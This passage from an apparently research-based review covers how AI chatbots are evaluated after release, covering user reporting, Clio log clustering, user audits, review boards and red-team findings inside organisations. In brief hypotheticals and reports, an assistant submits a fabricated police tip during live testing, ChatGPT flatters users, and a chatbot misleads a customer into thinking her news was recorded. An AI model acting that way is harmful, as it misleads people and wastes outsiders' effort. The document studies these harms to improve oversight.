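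More participants do not solve these problems. In the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 20,000 employees in 12 organisations received licences and users reported saving 26 minutes a day, but the Department for Work and Pensions points out that this study had no formal comparison group either. If people overestimate the time they save, asking 20,000 of them makes the average more precise without correcting the overestimate. A department with too few licences for everyone could choose among the volunteers by lot and let the rest start three months later, which would give it a fair comparison at little extra cost.

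### Effects that take weeks to appear

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, ran a randomized trial to study effects that a single session can't reveal. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* describes 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions, which communicated by text, in a neutral voice or in a more expressive voice. They also assigned people to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked.

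The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down. At first, the voice versions seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence. But this advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot heavily, especially with the neutral voice, which a team testing for only an afternoon would have missed.

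People assigned to have personal conversations with the chatbot ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent on it. A reviewer who asked about only one of these outcomes would have missed that the effects were mixed.

The most widely quoted result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent, and to socialise less. This doesn't establish that heavy use caused these problems, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and loneliness may have led them to use it more. The study can show differences between the chatbot versions, because participants were randomly assigned to them. But everyone had a chatbot, so it can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

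The benefits service could follow trial participants for longer in the same way. It could contact them after their next two payments and compare what they had reported with what the rules required. This might show that a customer who left the chat satisfied had been overpaid and had to return the money.

### When a test reaches outsiders

Realistic tests can affect people who never agreed to take part. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade used Copilot most often to transcribe or summarise meetings, so colleagues without a licence could find their words in its output. An office at NIST must approve studies before they enrol anyone, but its review protects the people who enrol.

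The problem grows when a system can act as well as answer. Suppose a company tests on the live internet whether its assistant can fill in online forms. The assistant may find a police website that accepts tips about unsolved crimes and submit one it made up. A detective who reads it has less time for true tips, and the family in the case has no way of knowing that a test delayed the investigation. The company may not know either, unless someone checks what the assistant sent.

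The company could prevent this by cutting off live internet access during its tests. That would protect outsiders but make the tests somewhat less realistic, because a copy of a website may lack the odd forms and error messages that confuse a model on the real one.

The benefits service would face the same choice if it let its chatbot submit forms. A tester who makes up a family member should not be able to change a real household's payment, so early tests should use a copy of the case system with invented records. For a later trial on the live system, the service could limit which forms the chatbot may send, have a caseworker confirm each one, and check the logs every day. It should also tell the offices that receive the forms whom to call about problems, since they may be the first to notice them.

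## What is learned from users after release

Once a system is public, people ask it questions that no tester thought of. The organisation learns about the resulting problems only if someone reports them or staff look for them. A customer misled by the benefits chatbot may click a feedback button, complain or appeal against a decision. Reviewers also need to know which customers do none of these.

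### Who speaks up and who stays silent

Feedback buttons are the easiest way to collect complaints. Users can object while they still remember what they asked, and the software can attach the conversation. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 practitioners at nine companies, four of whom had built ways to report biased or harmful behaviour from inside a product. One stressed that teams need to know why a user objects, because a thumbs-down alone could mean that the answer was slow, rude or wrong. Buttons also miss problems that users don't notice straight away. A customer who wrongly believes that the chatbot has recorded her brother's arrival would probably click thumbs-up, much as ChatGPT's users rewarded flattering answers.

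Complaints tend to come later, when a customer gets a letter demanding money back. By then she may not connect the letter with a chat two months earlier, so the complaint form should include a question about where she got her information. The people who complain know that something is wrong, have time to write and expect an answer. Appeals leave out even more people, because only someone who has received a decision can appeal. If the chatbot wrongly convinces a man that he doesn't qualify and he never applies, he has no decision to appeal.

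Diaries and repeat interviews can help the organisation find problems before customers complain. It could ask 30 customers to note each use of the chatbot for two months and interview them after each payment, when a misunderstanding may have begun to cost them money. But people who agree to this probably have more time and find writing easier than most. Even among the civil servants in the Copilot trial, most returned no usable diary. It would help to pay participants and let them send voice messages instead of writing, and to interview customers who have stopped using the chatbot.

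People may also not know whether their experience counts as harm. Participants in an earlier study were unsure when they didn't know what had happened to other users, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Interviewers should therefore ask what happened and leave the question of harm for later. Dai and colleagues also suggest that an organisation could accept reports from users' families and from other people the system affects. The elderly woman whose son asks the chatbot on her behalf could then report problems herself.

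### How uneven reporting can reverse a ranking

Suppose the benefits service has 10,000 customers who are fluent in English and 10,000 who aren't. The chatbot harms the second group more often, but its members are less likely to report it:

| | Fluent in English | Not fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share harmed | 2% | 5% |
| People harmed | 200 | 500 |
| Share of those harmed who report it | 10% | 2% |
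| Reports | 20 | 10 |

Fluent customers have fewer than half as many problems as the others, but a manager who sees only the reports would conclude that they have twice as many. Adding customers would not correct this, since doubling both groups would produce 40 reports from fluent customers and 20 from the others, the same ratio.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out when reports can show that a group is at higher risk of harm. A group can be over-represented among reports because it suffers more harm, files more reports per harm, or both. If its share of reports is at least β times its share of customers, and it files at most b times as many reports per harm as customers overall, then its risk is at least β/b times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

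In the table, fluent customers are half of all customers but send two-thirds of the reports, so β is 1.33. They file one report for every 10 harms, while customers overall file 30 reports for 700 harms, so b is about 2.33. Dividing β by b gives 0.57, which matches the table, where fluent customers suffer harm at 57% of the average rate. But the service can't learn b from the reports. If it guessed 1.25, it would get 1.07 and wrongly conclude that fluent customers were at above-average risk.

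The researchers tried their method on vaccine and mortgage data, checking the totals repeatedly as reports came in. It identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that had first revealed the problem. But it looks for groups that report more than their share, so it would miss customers who rarely complain. To find them, the service could check the cases of 500 randomly chosen chatbot users from each group. Based on the figures above, it would expect to find about 10 people harmed in the fluent group and 25 in the other, correctly showing that the less fluent group is harmed more often.

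### From single reports to a pattern

Organisations can answer each complaint and still miss what the complaints have in common. Dai and colleagues compare two American systems in their paper on aggregated reporting. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends complaints about banks to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from looking at them together. In the vaccine reporting system VAERS, by contrast, officials watch for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Doctors had noticed individual cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of VAERS reports helped to show that the added risk was largely confined to younger men.

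The same approach can work for AI. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collected clinicians' comments on an AI scribe, a program that drafts notes from medical appointments. Grouping similar comments with software revealed several kinds of error that could endanger patients. A hospital can pass such findings to the developer and warn its own staff. But the comments came from clinicians, and patients with errors in their notes may never see those notes.

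Reviewers can use public incident records to think of harms they had overlooked, but not to estimate how often their own chatbot fails. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and the OECD's monitor gathers news headlines, but most entries in such collections describe news events involving any AI system. To estimate their own chatbot's failure rate, reviewers need an internal record that includes the date, the model version, the harm, the people affected and any near misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, since each group may know about failures the other has missed.

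What happens to user reports also depends on who collects them. A developer can fix the problems users report, but it can also ignore them or keep the findings private. Outside groups can publish what they find but have to rely on the developer to fix it. The Mozilla Foundation collected reports through a browser extension and found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for videos that people regretted watching, especially among people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything as a result.

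### How Clio summarises conversations

Conversation logs include people who never report anything. Reading them all would take too long and expose private matters, so Anthropic has a language model summarise them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how the system works:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. The software also records simple facts such as the number of messages.
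2. Another program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. It begins with a chosen number of central points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats.
4. The software discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
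5. A model reads samples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details. A further check removes any summary that still contains them.
6. The software arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the known topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing, although real conversations are probably messier. The researchers also audited a run on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such summaries, casts doubt on how well they protect privacy.

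The benefits service could use the same method to ask what the customer seems to think will happen next. That might reveal customers who wrongly believe they have reported a change, even if none of them has complained. But suppose the service protects privacy by discarding groups of fewer than 50 conversations, and 40 of the month's 40,000 conversations involve Vietnamese speakers with this false belief. The software would delete the group before anyone saw it. Combining two months would bring the total to about 80, enough to keep the group, but would delay the finding by a month. The privacy rule is therefore most likely to hide problems that affect small minorities.

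Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between privacy and detail, and warn that Clio can't find rare but serious events, prove that a behaviour is absent or show what people do after a chat. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. For instance, in October 2024 it used Clio to look for unforeseen misuse after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer.

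Anthropic also used Clio to find mistakes made by its safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. For each group of conversations, the researchers compared the classifiers' flagging rate with a language model's rating of how worrying the conversations were. The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit material. A team can add both kinds of mistake to its tests for the next release.

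### Users who investigate for themselves

Some users investigate problems as well as report them. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected 15 cases in which people came across harmful behaviour in ordinary use and tried to understand it, and studied four closely. In the best-known case, from September 2020, a Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague, and Twitter's automatic preview showed only him, the lighter-skinned man. He swapped their positions and got the same result. Others posted pictures of the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama, and the preview showed McConnell whatever his position. When someone suggested that McConnell's red tie was the reason, the preview still showed him in a test with the ties swapped.

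Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it. After the outcry, it announced that it would rely less on automatic cropping and give users more control. Twenty months earlier, a user had noticed that the same software cropped out the heads of two women in a picture and kept those of two men. Few people discussed the complaint, and it had little effect. If Twitter had followed it up, it might have examined the software long before the outcry.

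The other two cases also show that publicity is a poor guide to whether a complaint is right. Business owners suspected the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of companies that refused to advertise. They discussed their evidence on Yelp's own forum, attracted wide attention and brought lawsuits, which failed for lack of proof. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category found that its overall score was still 2.5 out of 10. They were right, but they had no way to talk to one another on the site and received little publicity. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1.

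Shen and colleagues found their cases by searching news and social media, so they were unlikely to find complaints that nobody noticed. Their study shows that ordinary users can expose faults that a company's tests missed, but not how often they do. The OpenAI update that made its model flatter users was also unusually easy to expose, because it affected almost everyone and produced funny screenshots. A mistake in advice about food benefits for Vietnamese speakers would attract far less attention.

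In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system to help users carry out such investigations of generative AI. It lets users compare outputs from different prompts, see what others have found, fill in a structured report and have other people check it. In the study, 45 students wrote 164 reports and 84 crowd workers checked them. The researchers also consulted ten industry practitioners and concluded that the system helped users describe harms in ways practitioners could act on. The students were asked to look for harm, so their reports don't show how many problems customers would report unprompted.

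People who check a user's report can filter out mistakes, but they can also outvote the few who recognise a harm, as with the safety ratings in DICES. All 12 practitioners in the earlier interviews by Deng and colleagues found it hard to combine users' reports. One explained that in ordinary crowd work a team would exclude someone who always disagreed with everyone, but in an audit that person may be the only one who has seen the problem.

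*End-User Audits* presents a way to audit a system without relying on a majority vote. A user labels a small number of the system's outputs, and a tool called IndieLabel predicts how that person would judge the rest of a large test set. It uses collaborative filtering, the method film services use to recommend what people with similar tastes enjoyed. One person can then investigate a whole system from their own point of view, though most of the judgements are predictions that someone should check. *Vipera* (2025) helps people audit image generators by charting what appears in many images at once and suggesting what to examine next. Its user study found the tool effective.

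Half of the practitioners whom Deng and colleagues interviewed worried that inviting such audits would bring bad publicity. One recalled users who looked for the worst possible output and posted it on social media instead of reporting it. But users can do this without being invited, and they have more reason to post publicly when a company offers no useful way to report problems.

### One complaint from letter to reply

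In a hypothetical case, a customer tells the benefits chatbot in Vietnamese that her mother has moved in. The chatbot doesn't show her the warning and form button that the designer added after the mail-room tester's misunderstanding. Two months later, she receives a repayment notice for $240 and phones the payments office to say she had told the service about her mother.

The clerk asks the customer how, and she answers, "In the chat." Microsoft's support staff had not known what to do with complaints about Sydney, but this clerk has a form for chatbot problems. With the customer's permission, he attaches her conversation and sends the form to the chatbot team.

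The team then decides how urgent the problem is. Eight of the practitioners interviewed by Deng and colleagues said that companies prioritise some users' problems over others', and one attributed this to "yelling power". To avoid this, the person who rates the complaint sees what happened but not who complained. She rates the harm as serious and the frequency as unknown, and places the complaint ahead of a layout fault that has drawn 300 clicks. She doesn't leave the rating to users. *Beyond Bias Detection*, in which 110 members of the public assessed 13 government decision systems, found a gap between recognising bias and making it a priority.

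An engineer sends the customer's exact words to the same version of the model 20 times. The warning is missing from 14 replies. When he sends an English translation, the warning appears every time, so he knows the fault depends on the language. He then finds that all the examples in the model's instructions are in English.

He adds Vietnamese examples and tests again, and the warning appears in all 20 replies. With so few replies, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Since a missed warning can cost a customer money, the team stops relying on the model to give it. Ordinary software now shows the warning and the button below every answer, in the language of the conversation.

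The team also adds a regression test, which runs before every release to make sure an old fault has not returned. The test checks that the warning appears in each supported language. It also sends the customer's question 20 times, with her personal details changed, and fails the new version if any reply implies that the service has recorded her news. Without this second check, a future model's answer could contradict the warning printed below it.

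Repairing the chatbot does not help the people it has already misled, so two authorised members of staff search the past two months of logs. They find 79 other conversations with the same fault. Only one of the 80 customers complained, so counting complaints would have missed the other 79. The service checks all 80 cases and contacts everyone who still needs to report a change.

Finally, the service writes to the woman in Vietnamese. It explains what went wrong, apologises, tells her that it has cancelled her $240 debt and gives her the name of someone to contact if another demand arrives. If the team only improved the chatbot, she would still owe the money. If the law did not allow the service to cancel the debt, it would have to tell her so and explain how to appeal.

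### Whether repair reaches the people harmed

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, studied what followed 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies drawn mainly from the news. They first read a sample to develop categories of response, then had a language model apply these to the whole collection. A single incident could involve several responses:

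| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Acknowledging the harm, such as a public statement or outcry | 54% |
| Establishing responsibility, through an investigation or lawsuit | 47% |
| Changing products, rules or policies | 28% |
| Punishing those responsible or compensating those harmed | 15% |

The last row overstates compensation to the people harmed, because it includes fines, which usually go to the state. Only 65 incidents, or 6%, led to compensation. In one, a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 because its search suggestions had damaged his reputation. The responsible party made a public statement in 541 incidents, and developers or others changed the system's design in 112. Incidents were therefore more likely to lead to a redesign that could benefit future users than to compensation for the people already harmed.

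People harmed by AI systems also had little influence over the response. They appeared mostly as complainants and plaintiffs, and Xiao and colleagues found almost no cases in which anyone consulted them about compensation or a redesign. A company that redesigns a product without consulting them may fix the fault it understands most easily and miss the one that caused the harm.

These percentages are approximate. The language model's output matched human coders' judgements about which responses occurred 87% of the time. If it wrongly recorded compensation in 2% of the incidents without any, about 20 of the 65 cases would be mistakes. But news reports often miss private settlements and quiet repairs, so the true share could be higher. The benefits service's response would probably not appear in such a collection, since few newspapers would report that 80 customers had received a phone call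 and one had a debt cancelled.

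## What practitioners say happens to test findings inside organisations

The benefits service could fix its chatbot because the clerk had a form to send, an engineer could change the product, and someone could cancel a debt. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a real organisation works this way, so researchers ask the staff. They mostly interview responsible AI practitioners, people in industry whose work includes finding and reducing the harms of AI systems.

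*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were used in 106 of them, with an average of 27 participants, and fewer used surveys or workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review counts 130 studies with participants from the United States and nine with participants from Asia, though elsewhere it gives a much lower American share. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems rather than chatbots. All nine reviewers have published studies that qualified for the review, and five work at Microsoft, so they know the field well but are not independent of it.

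### More specialists, but little support

Practitioners say their work has become more organised. Before about 2022, many had never tested a system for fairness, and those who had often did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. Some discovered biases by chance. In studies published since 2023, more companies employ specialists, follow established testing procedures and keep internal databases of user-reported failures. Some companies now judge staff partly on the quality of their documentation. However, studies in finance, healthcare and human resources found companies that required fairness tests on paper but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to run them.

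Practitioners also ask users to help with testing, auditing and red teaming more than they used to, but usually through user researchers, and only after developers have settled the main features. A customer testing a chatbot at that point, for example, can still get the wording of an answer changed, but will have much more trouble persuading the team that the chatbot should not answer questions about eligibility at all.

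Organisations turn to their own staff partly because working with outsiders is difficult. Experts are expensive and busy. Privacy rules restrict the collection of demographic data, which makes it hard to recruit particular groups, and leaders don't like to show unfinished features to the public. Many teams rely on ordinary customer research or support desks, which aren't designed to detect unfairness or harm. A company can avoid several of these problems by testing with employees. But ten of the 12 practitioners whom Deng and colleagues interviewed for their earlier study of user audits had tested within the product team, and they reported blind spots. One product manager complained that much of the company's work on AI bias involved only its own employees, whose perspectives were "extremely limited".

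The most common complaint in the 161 studies is a lack of organisational support. More than 120 of them mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Teams are short of staff, especially designers, policy specialists and people who deal with users. They often have to fit their tests into the product team's schedule, which leaves time only for a superficial check. Start-ups have even fewer resources. The figure of 120 counts studies, not companies, and researchers who ask about obstacles will be told about some. Still, the complaint recurs from 2019 to 2025 across many roles and industries, so it is unlikely to come from only a few workplaces.

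### How findings lose their force

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who worked on or closely with red teaming of generative AI, which means testing systems to find their faults. Five were university researchers, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The paper's counts of participants vary slightly, so its totals are approximate.

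Eleven participants said that red teaming began after the software had been built, and four said that it sometimes began just before release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive rework, which gives managers a reason not to want one. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the blue team, the system's defenders, win. Another tester's team found that it could break into a weather-forecasting system and pause its sensors. The defenders could not repair the flaw, which lay in the system's basic design. Leaders had earlier been amused by the testers' fake disaster reports and had thought of using them for publicity, but they now ordered the attacks to stop.

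Findings can be lost for lack of numbers as well as through pressure. In Deng and colleagues' interviews, all 12 practitioners said they needed clear numbers to persuade leaders and colleagues. When developers asked one of them what percentage of users disliked a recommendation, the practitioner could offer only "a complex story", which a product manager called distracting and counterproductive. This is a particular problem for small internal tests, which can't give a useful percentage. The same practitioner described a vicious circle in which data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before they would approve studies with a new group of users, but that evidence was missing because nobody had studied the group.

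Five of the practitioners collected direct quotations from users to convince colleagues that a problem was worth fixing, and one thought that business owners found bad experiences more persuasive than graphs. That is another reason for the benefits service to log the mail-room tester's exact words, because an engineer who reads "Good, that's done then" will understand the fault.

Findings also disappear when the people who know about them move. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Interviewees described frequent reorganisations that broke up the relationships they depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects earlier staff had already tried. Product managers controlled the time and money for repairs and had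 launch dates to meet. Most were friendly about ethics work and said they wanted to help, but difficulties arose when helping would delay a launch.

An older survey, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), received 152 responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit of an AI system. Only 12 respondents audited their own employer's systems. Of the auditors, 80% had recommended changes that were not made. This figure counts anyone who had ever had a recommendation ignored, so it is not the share of recommendations that organisations ignore. When asked what they lacked, 28 of 43 named a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time, and 23 named the power to require changes before deployment.

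### Eight review boards

Some organisations send such decisions to a committee. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofit organisations. Eight had an algorithm review board, a committee that oversees how the organisation develops and uses its algorithms. The interviews took place between July and September 2023, and the boards differed widely:

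| Sector | What the board reviews | Members | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Systems chosen by risk | Volunteers | Advice only |
| Technology | Documents | Volunteers | Advice only |
| Health | Everything | Volunteers | Decides by majority |
| Health | Documents | Volunteers | Decides unanimously |
| Health | Everything | Part of the job | Co-chairs decide |
| Health | What developers ask it to review | Volunteers | Advice only |
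| Finance | Everything, in more depth where risk is higher | Part of the job | Decides by consensus |
| Finance | Everything, in more depth where risk is higher | Part of the job | Decides by consensus |

Of the eight boards, five could decide whether a system went ahead and three could only advise. All three boards whose members served as part of their job had the power to decide, compared with two of the five volunteer boards. Eight boards are too few to establish a pattern, but an organisation that takes its board seriously would plausibly give it both working time and authority. One interviewee said it was hard to get timely contributions from volunteers, whose main jobs came first.

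Members included privacy officers, lawyers, clinicians, statisticians and ethics specialists. A board like this can judge a finding from several angles, but only if someone shows it the finding. Two of the eight looked only at documents. If the document on the benefits chatbot gave an accuracy score but omitted the mail-room tester's session, a well-qualified board would probably approve the release.

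Four of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees worked in organisations where one person, such as a chief data officer, could approve algorithms. This is quick and makes it clear who is responsible. But interviewees worried that one person would have too much work, too narrow a range of knowledge or a conflict of interest, and that the arrangement might collapse when that person left. Three of the four organisations also had a board, so a single approver and a board can work together.

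### Decisions to make before the test

An organisation has to decide who commissions a test, who is responsible for each finding, when a finding goes to the board, who can stop a release and what people write down. These decisions are easier to agree on before anyone has found a problem, because nobody yet knows whose launch they will delay.

If the product team commissions the test, its manager can narrow the task or end the exercise early. Hiring outsiders does not necessarily prevent this, since both testers who described pressure to let the defenders win worked for red-teaming contractors. It is safer for a department that doesn't answer to the product's manager, such as risk or compliance, to commission the test and receive the results first. But an internal audit lead told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that risk and compliance was both the safest and the worst place for such a team,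 because everybody hated working with that department. Still, 10 of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed said integration with existing governance was important to success, more than named any other factor.

A finding should go straight to the person responsible for fixing the problem, because each extra person who must pass it on may fail to do so. Suppose a group of testers has an 88% chance of finding a problem, and the report must go through four people who each act on 80% of what they receive. The chance of a repair is 0.88 × 0.8⁴, or about 36%. Adding enough testers to raise the chance of discovery to 98% would raise the chance of a repair to only 40%, while removing one of the four people would raise it to 45%. In an organisation with a long chain of approval, shortening the chain may prevent more harm than adding testers.

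An owner may also do nothing, so the finding needs a deadline and a route to someone more senior. Salesforce's ethical bugs have both in principle. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues likewise recommends named people responsible, dedicated staff and a clear path for escalating concerns. For the benefits chatbot, the designer might have ten working days to repair a serious fault or explain in writing why it can wait. After that, the finding would go automatically to the head of the service, so the tester would not have to complain about a colleague.

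People disagree about which findings deserve a board's attention. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes four practitioners reviewing the same kind of audit results. One began with the most frequent failures, and another put severity before frequency. A third started with privacy, fairness and breaches of policy, because her team would escalate these however rare. Four people can't represent an industry, but their differences show why a written rule is useful. The benefits service could send the board every finding that might cost a customer money, even if only one tester reported it, and leave most complaints about layout to the designers.

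The timing of a review matters as much as the rule. Practitioners told Ali and colleagues that reviews went well when a product was still an idea, but caused conflict when they began just before launch. Some of the boards in Hadley and colleagues' study review a system at several stages and can approve it with conditions. A board that had seen the plans for the benefits chatbot could have asked early on how customers would know whether they had reported a change.

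The written record should allow someone else to repeat the test. The practitioners in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* wanted to replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a repair. The benefits service already logs the exchange and the model version, but the record also needs the tester's goal and the reason the result was called a failure. If another model helped with the test, the record should include that model's version and what it wrote. Otherwise, if the number of failures falls, reviewers can't tell whether the system improved or the testing model changed.

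Models can also make the record longer without making it more accurate. In another part of the same study, auditors who used a model to draft their reports submitted a median of 52 words, compared with 16 for those who wrote unaided. But they submitted 150 of 160 drafts without editing them. A model might summarise the mail-room session as the user having "misunderstood the reporting process", which would blame her and omit the word "thanks" that caused the misunderstanding. Testers should write down what happened in their own words before they see a draft.

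Some organisations would rather not keep a record of test findings. Several of Costanza-Chock and colleagues' interviewees said that lawyers discouraged audits because a company that knows about discrimination may find it harder to defend itself. That risk is real, but leaving harm undocumented does not help the customers who suffer it. The record should also include findings the organisation has decided not to fix, with the reason and the name of the person who decided.

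### Advice or a release gate

In an advisory review, the product team hears the reviewers' opinion and decides for itself, while a release gate requires the team to wait for approval. Google relied on product leads to adopt its inclusion team's ideas voluntarily, and OpenAI's testers could object to the flattering version of ChatGPT but could not stop its release.

There is a good case for making ethical review advisory, because advice is quick and product teams may speak more openly to reviewers who can't block them. Several ethics workers interviewed by Ali and colleagues got results by befriending engineers and presenting ethical faults as product quality problems. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics". These methods would be harder for someone whom engineers saw as enforcing rules against them. Requiring approval before release can also be slow. An interviewee in finance told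 Hadley and colleagues that a low-risk system may pass almost instantly and a complex one in two weeks to a month, but a health interviewee described a process of more than a year for tools that work with electronic health records. Patients who would benefit from a good tool go without it during that time.

The argument for a gate is that advice tends to fail when it is most needed. A product manager will accept a suggestion that takes an afternoon more readily than a finding that would delay the launch by a month. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president was willing to defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a product. The results then depend on personalities, and ethics workers spent more effort on teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that didn't, although the unwelcoming teams may have needed them more. Hadley and colleagues'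 interviewees also found it harder to enforce responsibility where the board could not stop a system.

The choice between an advisory board and a gate depends partly on how much a gate discourages people from reporting problems. In a made-up example, a company's products contain ten serious faults. Teams tell an advisory board about eight and repair half of those, which makes four repairs. A gate would force them to repair every fault they disclose, but if fear of delay led them to disclose only five, they would repair five. The gate leads to more repairs as long as teams disclose more than four faults. An organisation can reduce the problem by having someone outside the product team run the tests, so that the findings don't depend on the team's willingness to report faults.

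A gate run by people, like an automated one, is only as good as its rules, and companies may keep those narrow. Some of Ren and colleagues' participants tested chatbots against lists of forbidden words, one with four to five thousand entries. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company did not want to be the least compliant in the industry on AI safety but would settle for second least, since regulators were unlikely to single it out. Even a strict gate adds little protection if a company writes its rules only to avoid being singled out.

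No study here compares the two arrangements in otherwise similar organisations, so the case for either rests on experience and reasoning. It is probably most sensible to combine early advice on everything with a gate for a short list of serious harms. In the benefits service, the gate would stop a release over an unrepaired fault that could make customers lose payments, but not over an awkward greeting. Whoever can overrule the gate should be accountable for the harm and should sign a statement accepting it.

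### What organisations owe staff who test

An employee who tests a chatbot, such as someone from the mail room, has to keep working with the people she has criticised, whereas a customer who dislikes it can say so and leave.

Raising concerns is already difficult for ethics specialists. One told Ali and colleagues that it was risky to call loudly for a product to slow down. Another left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to have to become a whistleblower and saw no protection if he did. Participants said the danger was greater for people from marginalised groups, who often cared most about the work because they had experienced discrimination. A tester such as a mail-room clerk has less standing than a specialist, though she may also have less to lose if her promotion doesn't depend on the product.

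Removing names from reports gives little protection in a small, varied group. If one of ten testers uses a screen reader, everybody will know who reported the screen-reader fault. Engineers need to know which software she used to repeat the problem, but they don't need to hear the recording of her complaint. A researcher from outside the product team could keep the recording, pass on the technical details, and ask her before quoting anything that would identify her. Managers could also help by treating a report of a serious fault as good work and saying so in front of the product team.

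The work tends to fall on people with little power. Three of the 12 practitioners in the earlier interviews by Deng and colleagues involved users in fairness testing on their own initiative, outside their official role. Ren and colleagues cite previous research in which companies treated AI ethics as a low-status chore and often gave it to women or other under-represented staff, as voluntary work that rarely advanced their careers. One of their own participants described a red team of four part-time interns, and another described a project that had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers.

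One woman said her company had gradually moved the checking of AI-generated pornography from men to women. Men who were uncomfortable with it had moved to other work or left, and managers considered women more likely to stay. This is one account, and only two of the 17 participants were women, so it can't show how common the practice is. Other participants also described the mental strain of such material, and most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. Organisations should limit how long anyone looks at it, provide professional help, and let people stop without losing their place on the team.

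Choosing testers for their differences can add to the imbalance. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 20 of whom use screen readers. Every quarter it runs ten tests, each with ten people, two of whom use screen readers. Those 20 colleagues will each test once a quarter on average, while the other 980 share 80 places and take part about once every three years. The company should count testing as working time, reduce testers' other duties to match, and give them credit for testing when they apply for promotion. If it can't spare its disabled staff that often, it should pay outside testers instead.

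Consent is harder to secure when the request comes from an employer. An employee may agree because she wants to help or because she thinks a refusal will look disloyal, and her signature doesn't show which. In universities and hospitals, an institutional review board checks how researchers treat the people they study. Hadley and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that such boards cover only research and that industry often doesn't need them. A company that describes its test as product development may therefore have nobody outside the project to check whether the testers could refuse.

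The benefits service could ask someone outside the mail room's management to send the invitation to a large group, so that no one has to turn down their own boss. The invitation should explain what testers will see, what the service will record and who will watch the recordings. People should be able to decline without giving a reason, or leave halfway through and have their recordings deleted. The service should tell managers only the hours they need to cover, not who declined. If nobody from a group it wanted agrees to take part, the service should accept that and recruit testers from outside the organisation.

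### Why interviews cannot count prevented harm

Interviews leave out many of the people who know most. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. Four participants refused to be recorded. The resulting picture could be too negative, because people with a grievance may be more willing to talk, or too positive, because people with the most serious accounts may be the least free to give them.

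People also remember their work as more orderly than it was. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study based on 22 interviews, tried to limit this by asking practitioners about datasets and articles they had already published. Researchers can check answers against the published work, but only when practitioners publish. The study notes that companies usually do their red teaming in confidential settings where researchers can't watch.

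Some interviewees may not know about the harm. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was well managed and such issues rarely surfaced. But academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

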